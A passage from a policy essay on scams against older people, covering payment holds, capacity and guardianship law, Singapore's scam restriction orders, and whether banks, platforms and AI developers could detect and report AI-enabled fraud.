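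Romance and investment scams are harder to interrupt, because the customer may still believe the scammer when the hold ends. Scammers have weeks to prepare the victim for the bank's questions, and language models can help them write the victim's answers. A hold may still give a trusted contact or caseworker time to persuade the customer, and it limits how much money leaves the account in the meantime.

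### The payments that the laws missed

A broker can delay only money held in a brokerage account. "Goldstein" wanted Schildhorn to use a bitcoin machine, Sharon Brightwell gave cash to a courier, and Deborah Del Mastro and her husband sent money to Mexico from shop counters. The typical state law in the study would not have let anyone delay those payments. An adviser could have stepped in only if the victim first had to withdraw the money from savings.

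A law that lets staff hold suspicious payments does not help stop an instant transfer from a phone, because no employee sees the transfer before it goes through. It also does not help with gift cards, unless the victim first asks a teller for a large amount of cash to buy them.

These gaps matter less for the largest losses. Investment fraud made up nearly half of the losses that older people reported to the FBI in 2025. People who lose hundreds of thousands of dollars to a fake trading platform often have to withdraw the money from retirement savings, many of which are held by brokers, advisers or mutual funds. This withdrawal may be the best chance to stop the fraud, but it is easy to miss. The customer may move the money to their own bank account and send it to the scammer from there, so the adviser sees only a retired client making a large withdrawal.

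The customer must also have named someone to call. In a 2024 survey that InvestmentNews describes, 42 percent of investors had named a trusted contact, up from 38 percent three years earlier. Just over half had not, but nearly half of those said they would if asked. FINRA has proposed letting firms say "emergency contact" instead of "trusted contact" and letting customers name one person for all their accounts at a firm. The Alabama official's experience suggests these small changes could matter more than a longer hold.

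Staff must also recognise the scam, and AARP's BankSafe programme trains them to do this. In a BankSafe report, AARP (2022) cites a study from early in the pandemic in which roughly 57 percent of older adults had encountered a COVID-related scam attempt and 9 percent had sent a payment. Most scam attempts therefore never reach a cashier. The scammer has already convinced the customers who do come to the counter, and they are unlikely to say that anything is wrong.

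### Should a bank pay for doing nothing?

None of these rules penalises a firm for letting a suspicious payment through. A customer could try suing, but California's courts have ruled out negligence claims based on the reporting law. In *Das v. Bank of America* (2010), a state appeal court also held that a bank "assists" in financial abuse, and so is liable under the state's elder abuse law, only if it knows about the abuse. A teller who has doubts about a wire transfer but asks no questions does not have that knowledge, so the ruling gives banks little reason to find out more.

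California state senator Bill Dodd tried to change this with Senate Bill 278. An early version would have made institutions liable for elder financial abuse if they "should have known" about the fraud. The California and Nevada Credit Union Leagues predicted a huge rise in litigation, and when the bill stalled, they called it a "MAJOR VICTORY".

Dodd proposed a narrower bill in 2024. *California elderly financial fraud bill passes placing banks on hook for losses* reports that it would have required banks and credit unions to ask customers aged 65 or over to name a trusted person. If they suspected fraud behind a transfer or withdrawal of $5,000 or more, they would have had to notify that person and halt the transaction for three business days. An institution that failed to set up these controls would have been liable for the customer's losses only if it had shown "reckless disregard" for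 the law. The bill covered only transactions in which an employee helped the customer, so it would not have applied to money a customer sent from her phone.

Both houses passed the bill by large majorities that August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 28 September. He objected that the mandatory hold could delay legitimate transactions and restrict people's access to their own money, "undermining the financial independence of affected account holders" (California Office of the Governor, *SB 278 Veto Message*, 2024). CalMatters (2024) reports that he also wanted further legal review and encouraged legislators to keep working on the idea.

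Carlin and colleagues' results offer some support for leaving holds optional. Reports and crimes fell under laws that neither rewarded firms for delaying payments nor punished them for failing to. The researchers also found no increase in regulatory action against advisers. An increase might have suggested that advisers were abusing the new powers. But the study did not compare optional holds with compulsory ones, so a law with penalties might have prevented more crimes. It might also have delayed many more honest payments, just as a penalty for failing to report encourages doubtful reports.

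Voluntary holds may also work less well in banks than they did among advisers. When a scammer takes a client's savings, the adviser loses the fees for managing them. The draft found larger effects where advisers had wealthier clients, which may reflect this incentive or may be because those advisers know their clients better. A bank earns little from most older customers' current accounts and often does not have to bear the loss if the customer authorised the payment. It therefore gains less than an adviser from delaying a payment, and has more reason to worry about angering a customer who needs the money that day.

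## When may others stop an older person from sending money?

In the United States, Adult Protective Services generally cannot stop an adult with decision-making capacity from paying a scammer. Anyone who wants to override the adult's choice usually has to convince a court that the adult lacks capacity, and many scam victims have it. A brief delay is easier to justify than a finding of incapacity because it gives someone time to correct the false belief behind the payment. A delay becomes harder to justify once the victim has heard the evidence and rejected it. In that situation, police in Singapore can issue an order blocking most of the person's banking for up to 180 days, whatever the person's age or mental condition. They had issued only 14 of these orders by late March 2026.

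### Capacity and the right to refuse

Victims can usually refuse APS services if they have the cognitive capacity to make that decision, according to Kohn and colleagues. Suppose a caseworker visits a 78-year-old who is wiring money to a fiancé she has never met. The caseworker can explain how romance scams work, offer counselling and tell the police. But if the woman has capacity and refuses help, the caseworker cannot cancel her next transfer. The same rule protects a woman who gives half her savings to her church, or lends that much to a grandson who has never repaid a loan.

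The same person may have the capacity to choose a doctor but not to judge a complicated investment. Assessors commonly look for four abilities: stating a choice, understanding the relevant facts, appreciating how they apply to one's own situation, and reasoning about the options. The psychologist Peter Lichtenberg has developed scales for financial decisions, with questions about the actual transaction instead of general tests of memory or arithmetic. *Financial Exploitation and Client Capacity* (Kuehn, 2025), a guide for APS workers, quotes Lichtenberg and colleagues as observing that most older adults, "even those with mild dementia", can say what they want to do and why. The difficulty for APS is determining whether the decision was informed.

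An articulate client may still have serious trouble handling money. *Stripped of Funds, Stripped of Rights* (Diller and Salzman, 2021) cites evidence that financial ability is often among the first things people lose when their cognition declines. Some older people also become worse at judging whom to trust. Either loss could go unnoticed in an ordinary conversation with a caseworker or a bank teller.

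### When a court takes over

If an assessment confirms incapacity, APS can seek legal help for the client. The mildest option Kuehn mentions is a representative payee, who receives a person's benefits and spends them for that person. The most drastic, for "extreme cases", is guardianship, which applies to an estimated 1.3 million American adults.

Diller and Salzman, who run a law clinic, argue that after financial exploitation, courts often impose guardianship when something less restrictive would do and then fail to monitor the guardians, which is a serious flaw in a measure meant to protect someone's money. Full guardianship is also convenient for judges, because nobody has to return to court for wider powers when the person's condition worsens. Part of their evidence comes from the clinic's own clients, whom guardianship had served badly, and they accept that this is not a systematic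 sample. The National Academy of Elder Law Attorneys views guardianship more favourably, saying a guardian is sometimes necessary to prevent exploitation or recover stolen assets.

A court can also approve a single transaction or a limited protective arrangement without restricting the person's other rights. Another alternative is supported decision-making, in which people the older person trusts explain the options but the older person decides. That could work well for someone who is unsure about an investment, but it does little for a victim whom the scammer has told to keep the payments secret.

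### Reasoning well from a false belief

Sharon Brightwell, the Floridian who gave $15,000 to a courier, would probably have passed a capacity assessment that afternoon. She could have explained that she was paying because she believed her daughter had been in a car accident and needed the money. Given that belief, paying was reasonable. A finding of incapacity would have been wrong, and she could have lost control of all her money because she had believed one lie.

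But she wanted to help her daughter, and handing cash to a criminal's courier could not do that, so it would be odd to defend the payment as an exercise of her autonomy.

Understanding, one of the four abilities, is tested by whether a person is able to understand the relevant facts. An assessor might object that Brightwell failed to understand them, but a short call to her daughter would have corrected her mistake. Someone who buys a house without knowing about its hidden rot doesn't lack capacity either.

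The test is harder to apply to victims who hear the truth and do not believe it. The Star's *Elon Musk ‘needed’ her to save his business* (2026) reports on a 75-year-old Singaporean who sent about S$600,000 over three years to someone she believed was Musk. In April 2025, Standard Chartered Bank noticed that she was trying to transfer another S$67,000, and the police told her daughters. Neither her daughters nor the police could convince her that it was a scam. She told her daughters that Musk had introduced her to Donald Trump and Mark Zuckerberg and that she was helping to manage their finances.

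Her beliefs sound like delusions, and doctors diagnosed psychosis in late 2025. But the scammers had used AI to impersonate Musk on video calls, so she had what looked like good evidence. Such calls make capacity harder to assess. An assessor who doesn't know about them may mistake deception for mental illness, and relatives who know about the scam may blame it for symptoms of mental illness. The calls also let the scammer counter each warning, because the victim can call "Musk" again and see his face.

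### Mill's unsafe bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined an official who sees someone about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe and has no time to warn them. Mill thought the official could seize the person and turn them back without really infringing their liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and the person does not want to fall into the river. Similarly, Brightwell did not want to give $15,000 to a criminal.

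Philosophers call this kind of interference soft paternalism. It stops people from acting on choices that are not fully voluntary, for instance because they are deceived or delirious. Hard paternalism overrides even an informed choice for the person's own good. Joel Feinberg, who defended soft paternalism in *Harm to Self* (1986), also allowed temporary interference to find out whether a choice is voluntary. A bank teller usually does not know whether the customer's daughter has really been arrested, but on Feinberg's view the teller may hold the payment long enough to check.

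Mill allowed less interference than the bridge example suggests. When harm is possible but not certain, he thought others should warn the person and then let them decide. He made exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and people in a "state of excitement or absorption" that prevents them from thinking properly.

#### A panicked parent

A parent who has just heard their child's cloned voice crying is clearly in Mill's "state of excitement". The delay can be very short, since one call to the child will normally show whether the child is really in trouble. No one has to assess the parent's capacity, which nobody could do properly in those few minutes.

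If the story is true, the delay may keep a daughter in custody for another hour or two while the bank checks. That is unpleasant for her, but minor compared with the $15,000 her mother might lose without the check. In most such cases, the check would help the family even if the emergency were real.

#### A romance victim who has been warned

*Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill* (Sun, 2025) describes a 64-year-old woman whose online suitor claimed to be working on an oil rig and promised to come to Singapore to marry her. For about two years he asked her for money to buy equipment or pay his workers. She kept paying after her family and the police told her it was a scam. By the time the police convinced her, she had lost about S$400,000.

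On a strict reading of Mill, her family and the police could rightly do no more than warn her. But a warning informs only someone who believes it. After the warnings, she was still sending money to help a future husband who did not exist, so the payments served her own aims no better than before. Soft paternalism therefore seems to support stopping her for as long as she believes he is real.

This is also a problem with the reasoning, because the belief may last for years. The authorities could use the same reasoning to stop someone from putting her savings into a hopeless but genuine business, or giving them to a preacher her children consider a fraud. One way to limit its use is to require strong evidence of a crime, such as other victims' reports about the same account, so that the authorities act on facts about the recipient rather than their opinion of the victim's judgement. The other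 is to set an end date for the intervention.

It would also help to ask the woman what she would want if the man turned out not to exist. If she says she would want her money back, delaying the payment serves her own wishes. If she suspects the truth and says the companionship is worth the money to her, she has made an informed choice, and only hard paternalism could justify stopping her.

#### A man with dementia

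A man with dementia may send part of his pension every month to a scammer posing as his girlfriend. Delaying a payment by two days may do very little to help him, because he may accept his son's explanation and forget it a few days later. If he can no longer understand or weigh the decision, capacity is the right test for whether others may stop him, and he needs a lasting arrangement.

His diagnosis does not settle this, given Lichtenberg's point about mild dementia. The arrangement also need not be guardianship. A representative payee could protect his benefits but not his savings. He may already have given someone a financial power of attorney. Kuehn recommends a planning guide with space for people to write down the signs that should prompt a trusted person to step in. Such a plan works only if he made it in time, but it is probably the least objectionable way to stop a payment, because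 he decided, while he was well, who should stop him and when.

### Singapore's restriction orders

Singapore's Protection from Scams Act 2025, in force since 1 July 2025, is meant for people like the woman with the suitor on the oil rig. Sun, then a minister of state for home affairs, told Parliament that victims had made the transfers themselves in 86 percent of the scams reported between January and September 2024. Before the Act, neither banks nor the police had legal power to stop a victim who insisted on paying.

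According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025), the Act lets the police send banks a restriction order if an officer reasonably believes that a person will give money to a scammer or borrow money for one, and if the order is necessary to protect that person. The police consider whether the victim is still in contact with the scammer, has already paid and still believes the story. They are supposed to use the order only as a last resort. For example, they may decide that a victim doesn't need an order if he agrees to let a trusted sibling monitor his payments through a joint account.

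The Parliament of Singapore's *Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2025) defines a scam victim as an individual, regardless of age or capacity, against whom someone commits or intends to commit a scam offence. The scammer can be anywhere in the world.

An order blocks the victim's outgoing transfers, cash machine use and credit. The police send it to the seven major retail banks by default, so the victim cannot switch to an account at another of them. The police can add a smaller bank if they suspect the victim will use it. Victims have to ask the police to release money to live on. Each order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it five times. It lapses after 180 days, even if the victim is about to pay the scammer again.

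Sun, closing the same debate, said that responsibility must then lie with the individual. Hazel Poa, a member of Parliament, had suggested letting people opt out, since the money is theirs. The government did not accept this and said the time limit was its way of respecting autonomy. If people could opt out at any time, the option would be fairly useless, because scammers would tell their victims to use it. The proposal would be stronger if people had to opt out months in advance, before any scammer had contacted them.

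Appeals are the weakest part of the scheme. The victim or a joint account holder can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final, and the order stays in force during the appeal. The police therefore decide whether to restrict someone, how much of their own money they may have, and whether to uphold the restriction on appeal.

#### How the police have used the orders

The government expected to issue five to ten orders a month, but it had issued only 12 by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). The police had lifted one because the person was no longer at risk, two had run for the full 180 days, and nine were still in force. Mothership's *S'pore woman, 75, thought she was speaking to Elon Musk* (2026) reports a total of 14 by 24 March. At five a month, there would have been more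 than 40 by then.

The low number could mean that the police are careful, that they usually persuade victims without an order, or that they seldom hear about stubborn victims in time. The second explanation has some support. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) estimates that the police and their partners prevented at least S$127.1 million in losses in the first half of 2026 by intervening with victims, and a handful of orders could hardly have prevented that much. Whatever the reason for the low number, the orders cover only a tiny share of scams. Victims reported 16,821 cases in those six months, and they had made the payments themselves in about four-fifths of them.

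The woman who believed in "Musk" received the first order, on 10 July 2025, and it ran for the maximum time. It did not change her mind. She contacted an estate agent to sell her home, and when her husband of 50 years refused to let her, she told him she wanted a divorce. She still talks to the scammer. But the order kept the couple's remaining savings safe until doctors had diagnosed her psychosis and her daughters had activated a lasting power of attorney, which lets them manage her finances. One daughter said that without the order, her 83-year-old father might not have been able to have heart surgery in January 2026.

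The Star also interviewed "Charlie", a man in his 70s who had put S$8,000, most of his savings, into a fake trading app. An officer spent more than two weeks trying to persuade him before the police issued an order in November 2025. Charlie was unmoved, because the app showed S$80,000 in profits. He realised it was fake in January, when he could not withdraw the money.

The stated purpose of an order is to give the police more time to persuade the victim, but persuasion failed in both cases. The extra time helped in other ways, allowing a diagnosis in one case and allowing the fraud to become apparent in the other. Two cases are very little evidence, and these two may be unusually favourable to the law because the daughters gave their interview at a police complex, and people who resented an order would be less likely to take part.

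### Objections to stopping payments

#### Suspecting people because of their age

In 1982, Lawrence Faulkner called mandatory reporting an "inappropriate, ineffective and ageist" response to elder abuse. Nina Kohn and colleagues cite her 2009 article, "Outliving Civil Rights", for the concern that reporting laws infringe older people's rights, especially when professionals must disclose confidential information about people of sound mind.

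Both critics were writing about reports, not payment holds. A hold interferes more directly with what people do with their money, but a bank that rings the customer's daughter and then releases the payment doesn't have to tell the state anything. The critics' objection to using age as the criterion still applies to any hold that covers only customers over 65, because a healthy 70-year-old would have to explain a large payment that a 50-year-old could make without question.

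Singapore's figures suggest that age is a poor criterion for intervening in scams. Nearly two-thirds of scam victims in the first half of 2026 were under 50, and only 14.4 percent were elderly. The cases Sun used to argue for the law included that of a 33-year-old man who lost S$200,000 and then tried to borrow from his parents to invest more. Elderly victims did lose the most on average, about S$42,000 each, compared with S$17,000 for people aged 30 to 49. Their larger losses are a good reason for banks to pay close attention to large payments by older customers, but they don't justify giving those customers fewer rights when a law can depend instead on whether someone is deceiving the customer.

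An age-neutral law can still affect mainly older people. Both recipients The Star describes are in their 70s, but the ministry's figures do not give the ages of the others.

#### Making victims afraid to tell anyone

Diller and Salzman note that many older victims keep quiet because they are ashamed or fear that others will take away their financial independence. They cite a 2011 study estimating that the authorities heard of only one in 44 cases of elder financial exploitation. Fear of losing that independence cannot explain all of the silence, and nobody has separated its effect from that of shame or of loyalty to a relative who steals from them. But a woman who has begun to doubt her online fiancé ought to talk to her bank, and she may not if she thinks the bank will have her accounts frozen.

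A short hold on one payment should frighten people much less than guardianship, because the customer keeps control of everything else. Singapore's orders fall between the two. They end automatically, but for up to six months the victim needs police permission to spend her own money, even on groceries.

#### Harm from delays

Wrongly stopping a payment can leave someone unable to pay the rent or complete the purchase of a house. Even a correct decision causes problems. Singapore's orders stop automatic bill payments because the banks said that exempting them would require major changes to their systems. For the same reason, the orders cover joint accounts that need every holder's consent for a payment, although the government had wanted to exempt them. A husband who has not been deceived can therefore lose normal access to his own savings. Ten of the first 12 people placed under orders asked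 the police to release money for ordinary expenses, and the police approved all ten requests. The government has decided not to prioritise milder restrictions, such as a daily spending limit.

Kuehn also quotes Lichtenberg as warning that unnecessarily limiting older people's autonomy can lead to more health problems and shorter lives. This concern is stronger for an indefinite guardianship than for a hold of a day or two.

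Governments tend to expand powers of this kind. The Parliament of Singapore's *Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026) keeps the existing test for restriction orders but adds orders against accounts and people that the police suspect of helping scammers. The new orders can limit a person's services for up to three years. CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026) reports that, before the bill passed in September, members of Parliament raised concerns that innocent people could lose access to their accounts.

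Some of those people may be scam victims themselves. Charlie's "trading mentor" had sent him other victims' money to invest, which made him an unwitting money mule. Goh (2026) said in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* that first-time mules will generally face a year of restrictions, during which they can still bank in person. One member asked for an appeal channel outside the police, but the government had not committed to one when the bill passed.

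### What the orders have that APS lacks

An APS caseworker who believes a client is about to pay a scammer can advise the client, call the police or go to court, but cannot block the payment. Guardianship is the strongest court remedy, and it differs from a restriction order in almost every respect.

| | Singapore restriction order | US guardianship over property |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | The person is likely to pay a scammer and needs protection | The person lacks capacity |
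| Who decides | The police | A court |
| Effect | Blocks payments and borrowing, except for approved expenses | A guardian makes the financial decisions |
| Duration | 180 days at most | Usually no fixed end |
| Appeal | To the Commissioner of Police | To a higher court |

The most useful difference is that Singapore's police can protect a competent person from deception without having to find that the person is mentally impaired. They can also act at every major bank at once, while an American brokerage firm's hold applies only to the account it manages. But restriction orders go only to banks, so they cannot stop someone from sending cryptocurrency that is already in an online wallet. Cryptocurrency made up 16 percent of Singapore's scam losses in the first half of 2026.

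American states could adopt a similar test without handing the decision to the police. A firm could hold a payment for a day or two on its own suspicion, and a judge could extend the hold for a few weeks if there were strong evidence of fraud, without ruling on the customer's capacity. A prompt hearing would probably be necessary in any case, because the US Constitution bars states from taking people's property without due process.

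Giving the power to APS itself would be riskier. Caseworkers depend on clients letting them in and talking frankly, and clients may do so partly because they know they can refuse whatever the caseworker suggests. A client might not open the door if she knew the caseworker could freeze her bank accounts.

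## Who could notice an AI-enabled scam, and should they have to report it?

Reporting laws rely heavily on doctors, social workers and police officers, who rarely see an AI-enabled scam in time to stop it. Banks, cryptocurrency exchanges, messaging platforms and AI companies can see parts of a scam while it is going on, but most of what their software flags is likely to be innocent. If the law made them send every suspicion to Adult Protective Services, false alarms would overwhelm the caseworkers. A narrower duty to report confirmed scam accounts could help if the reports reached someone who can act within hours, but no single agency in the United States has that job.

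### What each observer can see

| Observer | What they can see | When |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives | Whether the story is true | Within minutes, if the victim calls them |
| Doctors | Memory, mood and judgement | At a few appointments a year |
| Banks | The payment and the customer's usual habits | Just before the money leaves |
| Cryptocurrency exchanges and kiosks | The purchase and the receiving wallet | At the time of payment |
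| Telephone carriers | The number and the pattern of calls | During the call |
| Dating and messaging platforms | Accounts, contacts and sometimes messages | Often weeks before the first payment |
| Voice-cloning services | The recording and often the script | Before the call |
| Developers of AI models | The scammer's requests, if the model runs on their servers | Throughout the scam |

Relatives are very well placed to detect a scam that uses a cloned voice, because they can call the person supposedly in trouble, as Gary Schildhorn's family did. In a slower scam, a son who visits on Sundays may notice only that his mother is always on her phone and suddenly short of money.

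A doctor may see the same patient for years. That helps with dementia, which develops slowly, and it gives the doctor several chances to ask about an online romance that has lasted a year. A cloned call may be over in an hour, so it will almost certainly fall between two appointments. Finding out late can still be useful, because people who have paid one scammer often meet another. Winters (2026), in *The AI Deception Machine*, testimony for the Consumer Federation of America, cites a recovery programme for victims of romance and cryptocurrency scams in which 44 percent of participants had dealt with two or more cybercriminals. (People who join such a programme are probably not typical victims.)

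Banks see the payment but usually know nothing about the conversation behind it. A teller can ask what a withdrawal is for, while software can only compare a transfer with the customer's habits. The bank that receives the money may be better placed to notice a scam than the bank that sends it. If a two-week-old account collects large transfers from five pensioners in different states, and its owner empties it every evening, then regardless of what the pensioners believe they are paying for, the owner is probably a money mule.

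A cryptocurrency exchange can check whether the receiving wallet's address appears in earlier victims' complaints. The operator of a cryptocurrency kiosk can do the same, and can also see that a first-time customer has just inserted $9,000 in cash. But kiosks are generally in shops whose staff have no part in the transaction, so there may be nobody to ask the customer about the payment.

Telephone carriers can often tell whether a caller has faked their caller ID, and they can identify a number that makes thousands of short calls a day. A scammer who calls a few chosen parents from a prepaid phone creates no such pattern. Carriers do not normally listen to calls, and wiretapping law generally forbids it.

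Dating and messaging platforms can observe a romance scam for longer than anyone else. An account's behavior is probably better evidence than its messages. An account that contacts 200 widows in a week is suspicious whatever its messages say, but the three safety filters that Gressel and colleagues tested flagged none of their romance-baiting conversations. Encryption also prevents some services from reading messages. With fake investments, the platform may have sold the scammer an advertisement, in which case it has the advertiser's payment details. Winters notes that the Consumer Federation of America sued Meta in April 2026, alleging that the company knowingly allowed scam advertisements and profited from them.

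A voice-cloning company can get an early warning of a scam, because the scammer needs a clone before making the call. Senator Maggie Hassan asked four such companies what they do with this opportunity. In her letter to ElevenLabs, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), she asked whether the company looks for phrases common in scams, how it checks that speakers have consented, and when it reports users to the police. Consumer Reports had examined six cheap or free cloning services and found that many neither required users to read a consent statement aloud nor collected identifying information about them.

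ElevenLabs has a list of "no-go voices", public figures whom users may not clone. The list might stop someone from faking Elon Musk's voice, but it wouldn't include a private person like Brett Schildhorn. A live consent check would protect private people better, because the scammer would have to persuade Schildhorn himself to read a sentence aloud. The check would not stop a scammer who clones voices on their own computer. Hassan's letter cites security researchers who found in 2025 that people with limited money and skill could already get tools for cloning voices in real time.

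Developers of language models can see what scammers ask their models to do. If a worker in a scam compound asks a chatbot to translate love messages to thirty different people, the account's history shows it. The insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed relied on ChatGPT, so OpenAI's servers presumably handled much of this work. But the developer does not see the payment, and a scammer's request to make a love letter warmer looks the same as anyone else's.

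Very few of these observers could tell whether a particular scam involved AI. Winters reports that even the world's leading deepfake experts can no longer distinguish generated material from real. A duty to report only AI-enabled scams would therefore make little sense, because a bank or doctor would seldom know whether it applied.

### Why most alerts are false

Few payments are fraudulent, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose customers of a hypothetical bank make 1,000,000 transfers, of which 200 are fraudulent. The bank's software catches 80 percent of the frauds and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest transfers.

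| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 9,998 | 10,158 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 989,802 | 989,842 |
| Total | 200 | 999,800 | 1,000,000 |

The software raises 10,158 alerts, of which 160, or about 1.6 percent, are for fraudulent transfers. The share is this low because there are 4,999 honest transfers for every fraudulent one, even though the software is 80 times more likely to flag a fraudulent transfer than an honest one.

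Suppose the law required the bank to report every alert to APS. The agencies have roughly one hotline worker or investigator for every 96 investigations a year, so if they accepted all the reports, they would need about 106 people working for a year. At around $550 per investigation, the cost would be $5.6 million, or about $35,000 for each fraud found. A sensible agency would screen out most of the reports, but it would have little basis for choosing among them, because it would know only that an older customer had made an unusual payment. Investigations also usually take weeks, and by then the money is gone.

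The same alerts would work much better as triggers for an automated check before payment. The bank could pause the transfer and ask what it is for, or tell the customer to ring their daughter on her usual number. The check would stop about 62 customers making legitimate payments for every victim. This would be a nuisance, but it would delay each of them by only a few minutes, and the victim would hear the warning while she still had the money. Many victims would ignore it, particularly those a scammer has coached for weeks.

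A bank can also use the inexpensive check to decide which cases a person should review. Suppose, again for illustration, that follow-up calls clear 95 percent of the false alarms and mistakenly clear 10 percent of the frauds. That leaves about 500 honest transfers and 144 fraudulent ones, so 22 percent of the remaining cases are fraudulent. Seven caseworkers could investigate them all. Requiring reports at this stage would be far more reasonable than requiring them for every alert, though 56 of the original 200 frauds would be missed.

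Better software would also help, but most alerts would still be false. If the software wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of honest transfers and still caught 80 percent of the frauds, it would produce about 1,160 alerts, and 14 percent of them would be real.

### The precedent in child protection

US technology companies already have a reporting duty for a different crime. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), a company must report apparent child sexual abuse material as soon as reasonably possible after gaining "actual knowledge" of it. Reports go to the CyberTipline, a national clearinghouse run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Companies do not have to search for the material, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*, a summary of the current law. A large company that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to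 $850,000 for a first offence and $1 million for a repeat offence.

The duty produces a very large number of reports. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a total of 21.3 million for the year, all but about 170,000 of them from companies. Most concerned users abroad, but over 2 million related to the United States, more than all the country's APS agencies received in fiscal 2023.

The law also affects the number of reports. In 2024 Congress extended the duty to the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking, and in 2025 reports of enticement rose by 158 percent and reports of trafficking by 323 percent. This is stronger evidence that a mandate increases reporting than most of the research on elder abuse, because the increase came in the categories that had become compulsory. It does not show that the crimes became more common. Over the previous decade, according to *Putting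 the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), CyberTipline reports grew steadily, largely in line with the number of social media accounts.

The system does catch offenders, and many of the 66 people in industry, law enforcement and civil society interviewed for the Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* called it enormously valuable. But police officers said they struggled to tell which reports mattered. Two reports might each describe someone uploading a single image, but only one might lead to a child whom the uploader was still abusing. An officer could not tell from the reports which to investigate first.

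#### Reports that nobody could use

Many reports lacked basic facts. NCMEC could not work out where the offence had happened in more than 10 percent of the industry's 2025 reports. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* gives figures by company. Only 4 percent of the dating app Grindr's 111,000 reports included a location. The AI developer xAI sent more than 135,000 reports, over 90 percent of which were at first useless to investigators because they contained too little information about the user. Nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports in the two newly compulsory categories had "consistency and quality issues", so extending the law brought in many poor reports as well as good ones.

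Amazon's AI division had the worst record. It sent about 1.1 million reports of possible abuse images in AI training data, and none gave the police a suspect or a location to pursue. When people at Amazon later reviewed the reports, they found that 99.6 percent were false positives and confirmed only 4,376, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. That is about one real case in 250, considerably worse than in the bank example.

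These reports also distorted the national statistics. NCMEC counted 67,000 reports related to generative AI in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, an apparent rise of more than twentyfold. A later version of NCMEC's page gives just over 400,000 for 2025, apparently because it leaves out Amazon's reports. If AI companies had to report scams, one company's badly tuned software could create an equally false impression that AI-enabled fraud had surged.

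The companies improved after Senator Chuck Grassley complained in letters to eight of them in April 2026. By August, NCMEC said that all eight had taken "substantive measures". Amazon began having people check certain detections before reporting them, and withdrew the false positives. xAI told Grassley that it uses NCMEC's feedback to make its reports more useful. APS has no comparable way to teach banks to write better reports.

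The US Constitution limits such feedback. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that NCMEC is a governmental entity or agent, so the Fourth Amendment's restrictions on searches apply to it. According to the Stanford researchers, NCMEC therefore avoids telling companies what to look for. If it did, a court might treat a company's search as a warrantless government search and exclude the evidence. An agency that collected reports of scams would have to be just as careful about what it told companies.

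### Would the same duty work for scams?

Scams are harder to recognise than abuse images. An abuse image is illegal whoever has it, and software can match a known image by its digital fingerprint. A message such as "I miss you, and I'm short for the rent" is a crime only if the sender is lying. A company would rarely have "actual knowledge" that a conversation was a scam, and under that threshold it could avoid the duty to report by not looking for scams. If Congress lowered the threshold to suspicion, companies afraid of fines would report large numbers of innocent conversations.

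Privacy is also a bigger concern. A report about a romance scam could include months of an adult's intimate messages and details of their health and savings. Some victims would not want a caseworker or police officer to read these, even if the aim was to help. A duty to report could also discourage people from seeking advice. A woman who has begun to doubt her online fiancé may paste his messages into a chatbot and ask whether he is real, which is among the most useful things a victim can do. She may not ask if she expects the company to tell the state.

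People can be warned about a scam without anyone filing a report. Google's Pixel phones can analyse a call on the phone itself and alert the owner to a likely scam, without sending the audio to anyone. This suits fake family-emergency calls, where nobody outside the conversation could respond fast enough. But the alert only helps if the parent heeds it on the screen while hearing what sounds like their child crying.

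Some scammers would respond to a reporting duty by switching to models that they run on their own computers, where no developer can watch them. An operation with 300 staff could probably manage this, and the authorities would then lose whatever the developer had been able to see. This is a real drawback but not a decisive one, because developers already close scammers' accounts when they find them. That gives scammers much the same reason to switch, and Gressel's interviews suggest that many had not. Those who stayed would tend to be less capable, so the reports would give a misleading picture of the scammers who had switched.

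#### What AI companies disclose already

Some developers publish accounts of the scammers they have caught. In August 2025, Anthropic described a bot on the messaging service Telegram, with more than 10,000 monthly users, that offered its Claude model among several AI tools for romance scams. That October, OpenAI reported on scam operations apparently based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. It also estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to carry them out. If that is roughly right, a reporting rule that deterred honest users from asking about suspected scams could do more harm than good.

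These accounts are useful to researchers and police, but the companies choose which cases to publish. A few case studies cannot show how many scam accounts a company found, how many it missed, or how many victims anyone warned. Hassan's letter asks ElevenLabs for such figures, including how many users it has banned for scams. In an earlier letter to Anthropic, also published by the Joint Economic Committee, Hassan and Senator Josh Hawley credit the company with prohibiting scams and phishing in its rules, but having a rule does not show that the company enforces it. In July 2026 two other senators wrote to the heads of nine leading AI companies, according to LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of services for older people.

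#### A narrower duty

A more workable law might require a report only after a company has closed an account for fraud and a person has reviewed the decision. The report could list the bank accounts, wallet addresses, phone numbers and usernames the scammer used. A bank could use those details to stop the next payment to the same account, and the company would not have to hand over the victim's messages. Human review would also remove most false alarms before the company reported them.

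Australia passed a similar law in February 2025. Its Scams Prevention Framework requires companies in industries the government designates to give the consumer regulator "actionable scam intelligence". They must also take reasonable steps to detect scams, so they cannot avoid reporting by not looking. The government chose banks, telecoms companies and some digital platforms as the first industries covered, which leaves out AI developers. An American version would be harder to write, because a legal duty to search users' messages would raise the Fourth Amendment problem that NCMEC takes care to avoid.

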